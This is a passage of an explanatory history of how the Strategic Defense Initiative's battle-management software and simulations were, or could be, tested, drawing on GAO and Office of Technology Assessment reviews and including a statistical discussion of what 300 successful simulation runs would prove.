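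The office thought the software might not even pass its peacetime tests. Soviet changes to missiles and decoys would require software changes, each of which could introduce new errors. SDIO replied that the problems were manageable and that the United States had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defense without complete system tests.

The office saw a case for deploying software that had passed every test available in peacetime. If the defense was meant to deter an attack and did so, nobody would ever need to know whether it would have worked against one. But this argument is about Soviet perceptions and gives no further reason to expect the defense to work.

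SDIO was investing far more in simulation than in better ways to write software. By June 1987 it had spent or committed about $276 million on battle management. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about $78 million of this was for battle simulations and simulation technology, $4.6 million was for proving programs correct, and $2.5 million was for new software engineering techniques.

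### The case for feasibility

Frederick Brooks, who wrote *The Mythical Man-Month*, a well-known book on large software projects, told a Senate subcommittee that existing methods were good enough to build the software SDI required. But he agreed with Parnas about many of the difficulties. In writings quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, Brooks said the hardest part was producing a complete and consistent specification, and he advised developers of large systems to plan to throw away their first version. His testimony left open how anyone would know, before a war, that engineers had succeeded in building the software.

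According to Adams, Parnas took Reagan's phrase "impotent and obsolete" literally, whereas Danny Cohen, the Eastport group's chairman, thought any progress toward a missile defense would be a major accomplishment. Phase I, as a partial defense, could tolerate errors that a perfect shield could not. But a 90 percent loss of performance would ruin even a partial defense, so Cohen's lower standard does not answer the concern about catastrophic failure.

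The Eastport group's own answer was its looser architecture, tested heavily in simulation. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) also argued for decentralization, and accused critics of attacking a centralized design that SDIO no longer preferred. In a decentralized defense, programmers could write and test smaller programs separately, and a failure in one would not spread to the rest. Private estimates put all the software for Brilliant Pebbles at just 700,000 lines. The foundation also pointed to Delta 180, a 1986 experiment in which SDIO intercepted a rocket in space with a million lines of code that took six months to write and worked the first time.

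Delta 180 is good evidence that a team can quickly write working software for one interception. It is much weaker evidence of how thousands of interceptors would behave together. Decentralization would help with that problem, but interceptors running copies of the same program would share its errors, so a decoy that fooled one might fool them all.

Comparisons based on program size are also unreliable. The Heritage Foundation put the Aegis software at about 16 million lines, while the Office of Technology Assessment gave about 2 million instructions for an Aegis ship's combat software. The two organizations were probably counting different things.

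The Heritage Foundation also accused critics of a double standard, since the United States had never launched a full nuclear attack to check that its own missiles worked. That comparison leaves out the Eastport group's point that offensive missiles work independently of one another, unlike the parts of a defense.

### Can a simulation stand in for an attack?

The foundation's most interesting argument was that software is especially suited to simulation because a program cannot distinguish simulated data from real attack data. This is correct in a narrow sense. If a simulator sends a program the same data a real attack would produce, with the same timing and on the same computer, the program should respond the same way. Simulation can therefore expose real programming errors, including some that appear only under heavy load.

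Even this requires the actual software to run in real time on hardware that behaves as it would in battle. Radiation from a nuclear explosion might change a bit in a computer's memory and spoil a calculation. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that such events were hard to simulate realistically enough to test the software's response.

A larger difficulty was that nobody knew what data a real attack would produce. The software could respond perfectly to everything in the simulation, and the defense could still fail in a real attack because the simulation was wrong. The hypothetical errors below show how results in the simulation and in battle could differ.

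| Where the error lies | Example | Would more runs of the same simulation find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Battle management software | The program drops tracks when its memory fills up | Yes, if a run creates a heavy enough load |
| Model of the enemy | Soviet forces attack in an order that nobody simulated | No |
| Model of decoys | Real decoys look more like warheads than the simulated ones do | No |
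| Model of nuclear effects | An explosion blinds a sensor for longer than the model predicts | No |

A mistaken assumption is especially hard to find if programmers build it into both the simulator and the defense software. For example, if the programmers of both wrongly believe that decoys cool faster than warheads, the defense software will sort the simulated objects correctly, and the test will appear to confirm the belief.

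GAO (1992) described a similar failure in civil aviation. After a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand in May 1991, investigators used a flight simulator to test what would happen if a thrust reverser, which normally slows the plane after landing, deployed in flight. In the simulator, a pilot could keep control. Wind tunnel tests then showed that the simulator's software was faulty, and after engineers corrected it, the simulated plane rolled onto its back and dived. Engineers could measure the 767 because it was a working aircraft, but most of the missile defense did not exist yet, and the decoys it would face were Soviet secrets.

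### What 300 successful runs would prove

Suppose SDIO had simulated 300 attacks, each chosen independently at random from a defined range of attacks, and the defense had never failed. If its true failure rate per attack is *p*, the probability of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. At a failure rate of 1 percent, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent, and at higher failure rates it is lower. Statisticians would therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 percent.

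By the same reasoning, showing that the defense would fail no more than once in 1,000 attacks would require about 3,000 runs without a failure. The Army's 1986 midcourse simulation took seven hours to run one small attack, so even 300 runs would have taken almost three months of continuous computing.

The result would also depend on what counted as a failure. Under the Office of Technology Assessment's definition of catastrophic failure, a run in which the defense stopped only 20 percent of the warheads it was expected to stop would count as a success. The figure would apply only to the version of the software that SDIO had tested, so SDIO would have to start the count again after a significant change.

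More importantly, the 1 percent limit covers only attacks like those in the simulation, and the Soviet Union would not choose its attack at random. If 1 percent of possible attacks could defeat the defense and Soviet planners found one, the chance of failure would be close to 100 percent.

The limit also assumes that the models are accurate. If there is a 10 percent chance that the decoy model is badly wrong, and the defense would fail in that case, the overall risk of failure is at least 10 percent, however many runs succeed. Reducing that risk would take better evidence about decoys.

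### The tests that SDIO dropped

Between June 1989 and May 1990, GAO reviewed SDIO's test plans. It interviewed SDIO officials, military officers and contractors, including Martin Marietta, and consulted experts at two national laboratories. It also compared successive designs and test plans and examined the System Simulator's specifications and software. GAO did not validate any test results, so its July 1990 report is better evidence of what SDIO intended to test than of how accurate its simulations were.

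The review found that Brilliant Pebbles had made the whole design uncertain. Once a commander switched them on, they could find and attack missiles without the two satellite systems that the Space-Based Interceptor relied on. In April 1990, SDIO's director told Congress that Phase I might not need either satellite system. A month later, SDIO officials said Phase I would include both.

Most of SDIO's system-level modeling had assumed the old design. GAO concluded that all the modeling and simulation done so far would be useless if the Space Surveillance and Tracking System no longer supplied tracks. That is probably too sweeping, since a good model of a radar or rocket could still be used in a new design, but SDIO would have to repeat its simulations of the complete defense. Brilliant Pebbles immediately made much of the earlier work obsolete, though they were closer to the independent weapons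 that the Eastport group favored and might eventually have made testing easier.

SDIO expected to settle the new architecture in 1991. But even before SDIO added Brilliant Pebbles, its chief engineer for Phase I did not expect detailed requirements for all the elements until 1994 or 1995. The models available for the President's 1993 decision would therefore represent elements that engineers had not fully defined.

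SDIO had also lowered its standards for testing. Before full-scale development, it originally required the System Simulator to run a complete battle in real time with actual hardware, software and people. By 1990 it required only software models, which did not have to run in real time. In its new test plans, SDIO also dropped the Pilot Command Center's planned connections to actual sensor and weapon hardware. The Pentagon's acquisition board reviewed neither change, having canceled its 1989 review of the program.

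A lack of money was part of the problem. SDIO's director had said that an informed decision on deployment depended on receiving $4.6 billion for fiscal 1990, but Congress provided $3.6 billion, citing general budget limits and major uncertainties in the program. SDIO then reduced, delayed or canceled many contracts and put off its decision on full-scale development by two years. It also dropped its plan to test the defense's communications network in real time before the President's decision.

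SDIO officials said they could still support a presidential decision with less information, though at increased risk. GAO answered that the officials might be able to justify delaying or canceling Phase I, but not deploying it. This distinction makes sense because, when a simulation's assumptions favor the defense, failure is a much stronger reason to stop than success is to build. GAO recommended postponing deployment until SDIO had a stable design and had tested it in real time with prototype hardware and software and human operators.

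### The Brilliant Pebbles simulations

By the time GAO reviewed the Brilliant Pebbles simulations in March 1992, SDIO had turned to defending against limited attacks. It was considering between about 700 and 1,000 interceptors, orbiting about 400 kilometers above the Earth. GAO reported these results from its simulations:

| Simulated attack | Result |
|---|---|
| 79 missiles that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War | About 69 intercepted |
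| Libyan intermediate-range missiles fired at Britain | All intercepted |
| Limited Soviet attack with intercontinental missiles | Most intercepted |
| Missiles from a submarine off the U.S. coast | Almost two-thirds intercepted |

The Iraqi case had the strongest evidence about the attack, because SDIO used Air Force data on the real missiles' launch points, targets and maximum heights. But the defense it simulated was still hypothetical, since nobody had yet built and tested a complete interceptor.

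Many of the simulations assumed instant, perfect communications. One SDIO study director said that his group's models also assumed perfect detection, tracking and interception, so their results were the best anyone could expect. Other simulations typically gave each interceptor an 80 or 90 percent chance of destroying its target, but contractors told GAO that this was too high. An interceptor has to succeed at several steps, including detecting, tracking, hitting and destroying the target. If there are five steps and each has a 90 percent chance of success, the overall chance is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. If each of 79 missiles faced a single interceptor, the defense would destroy about 71 at a success rate of 90 percent but only 47 at 59 percent.

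In 1987 an internal SDIO team examined ten of the organization's simulations, including some that SDIO later used for Brilliant Pebbles. The team found none completely acceptable as a general-purpose tool and concluded that their predictions were not credible enough to be the sole basis for decisions. SDIO paid for formal reviews of its simulations through fiscal 1990, then suspended them because money was short and the design kept changing. It compared the results of different simulations instead. Such comparisons can catch a programming mistake in one simulation, but not a false assumption that they all share.

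The NTF had run few of these simulations. Most had run on relatively small computers elsewhere, and some were adapted from programs for other weapons, such as air-to-air missiles. The NTF's main contribution was to host war games on commanding Brilliant Pebbles. SDIO planned to have three detailed simulations at the facility by 1993, one from each of the two competing contractors and a third, built with NTB staff, as a benchmark.

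In response to the review, SDIO's director, Henry Cooper, argued that incomplete data did not make simulations useless. He wrote that SDIO based its assumptions on engineering analysis and would revise them as test results arrived. GAO also considered the simulations valuable for design, but SDIO officials and contractors had told it that only testing could prove Brilliant Pebbles would work.

Reliable models of the whole defense would also require a settled design. *Strategic Defense Initiative*, a GAO report from February 1992, had urged the Pentagon to define a stable architecture and a BM/C3 design detailed enough to guide developers. The Pentagon did neither before it reorganized the program, and GAO closed the recommendations as no longer applicable.
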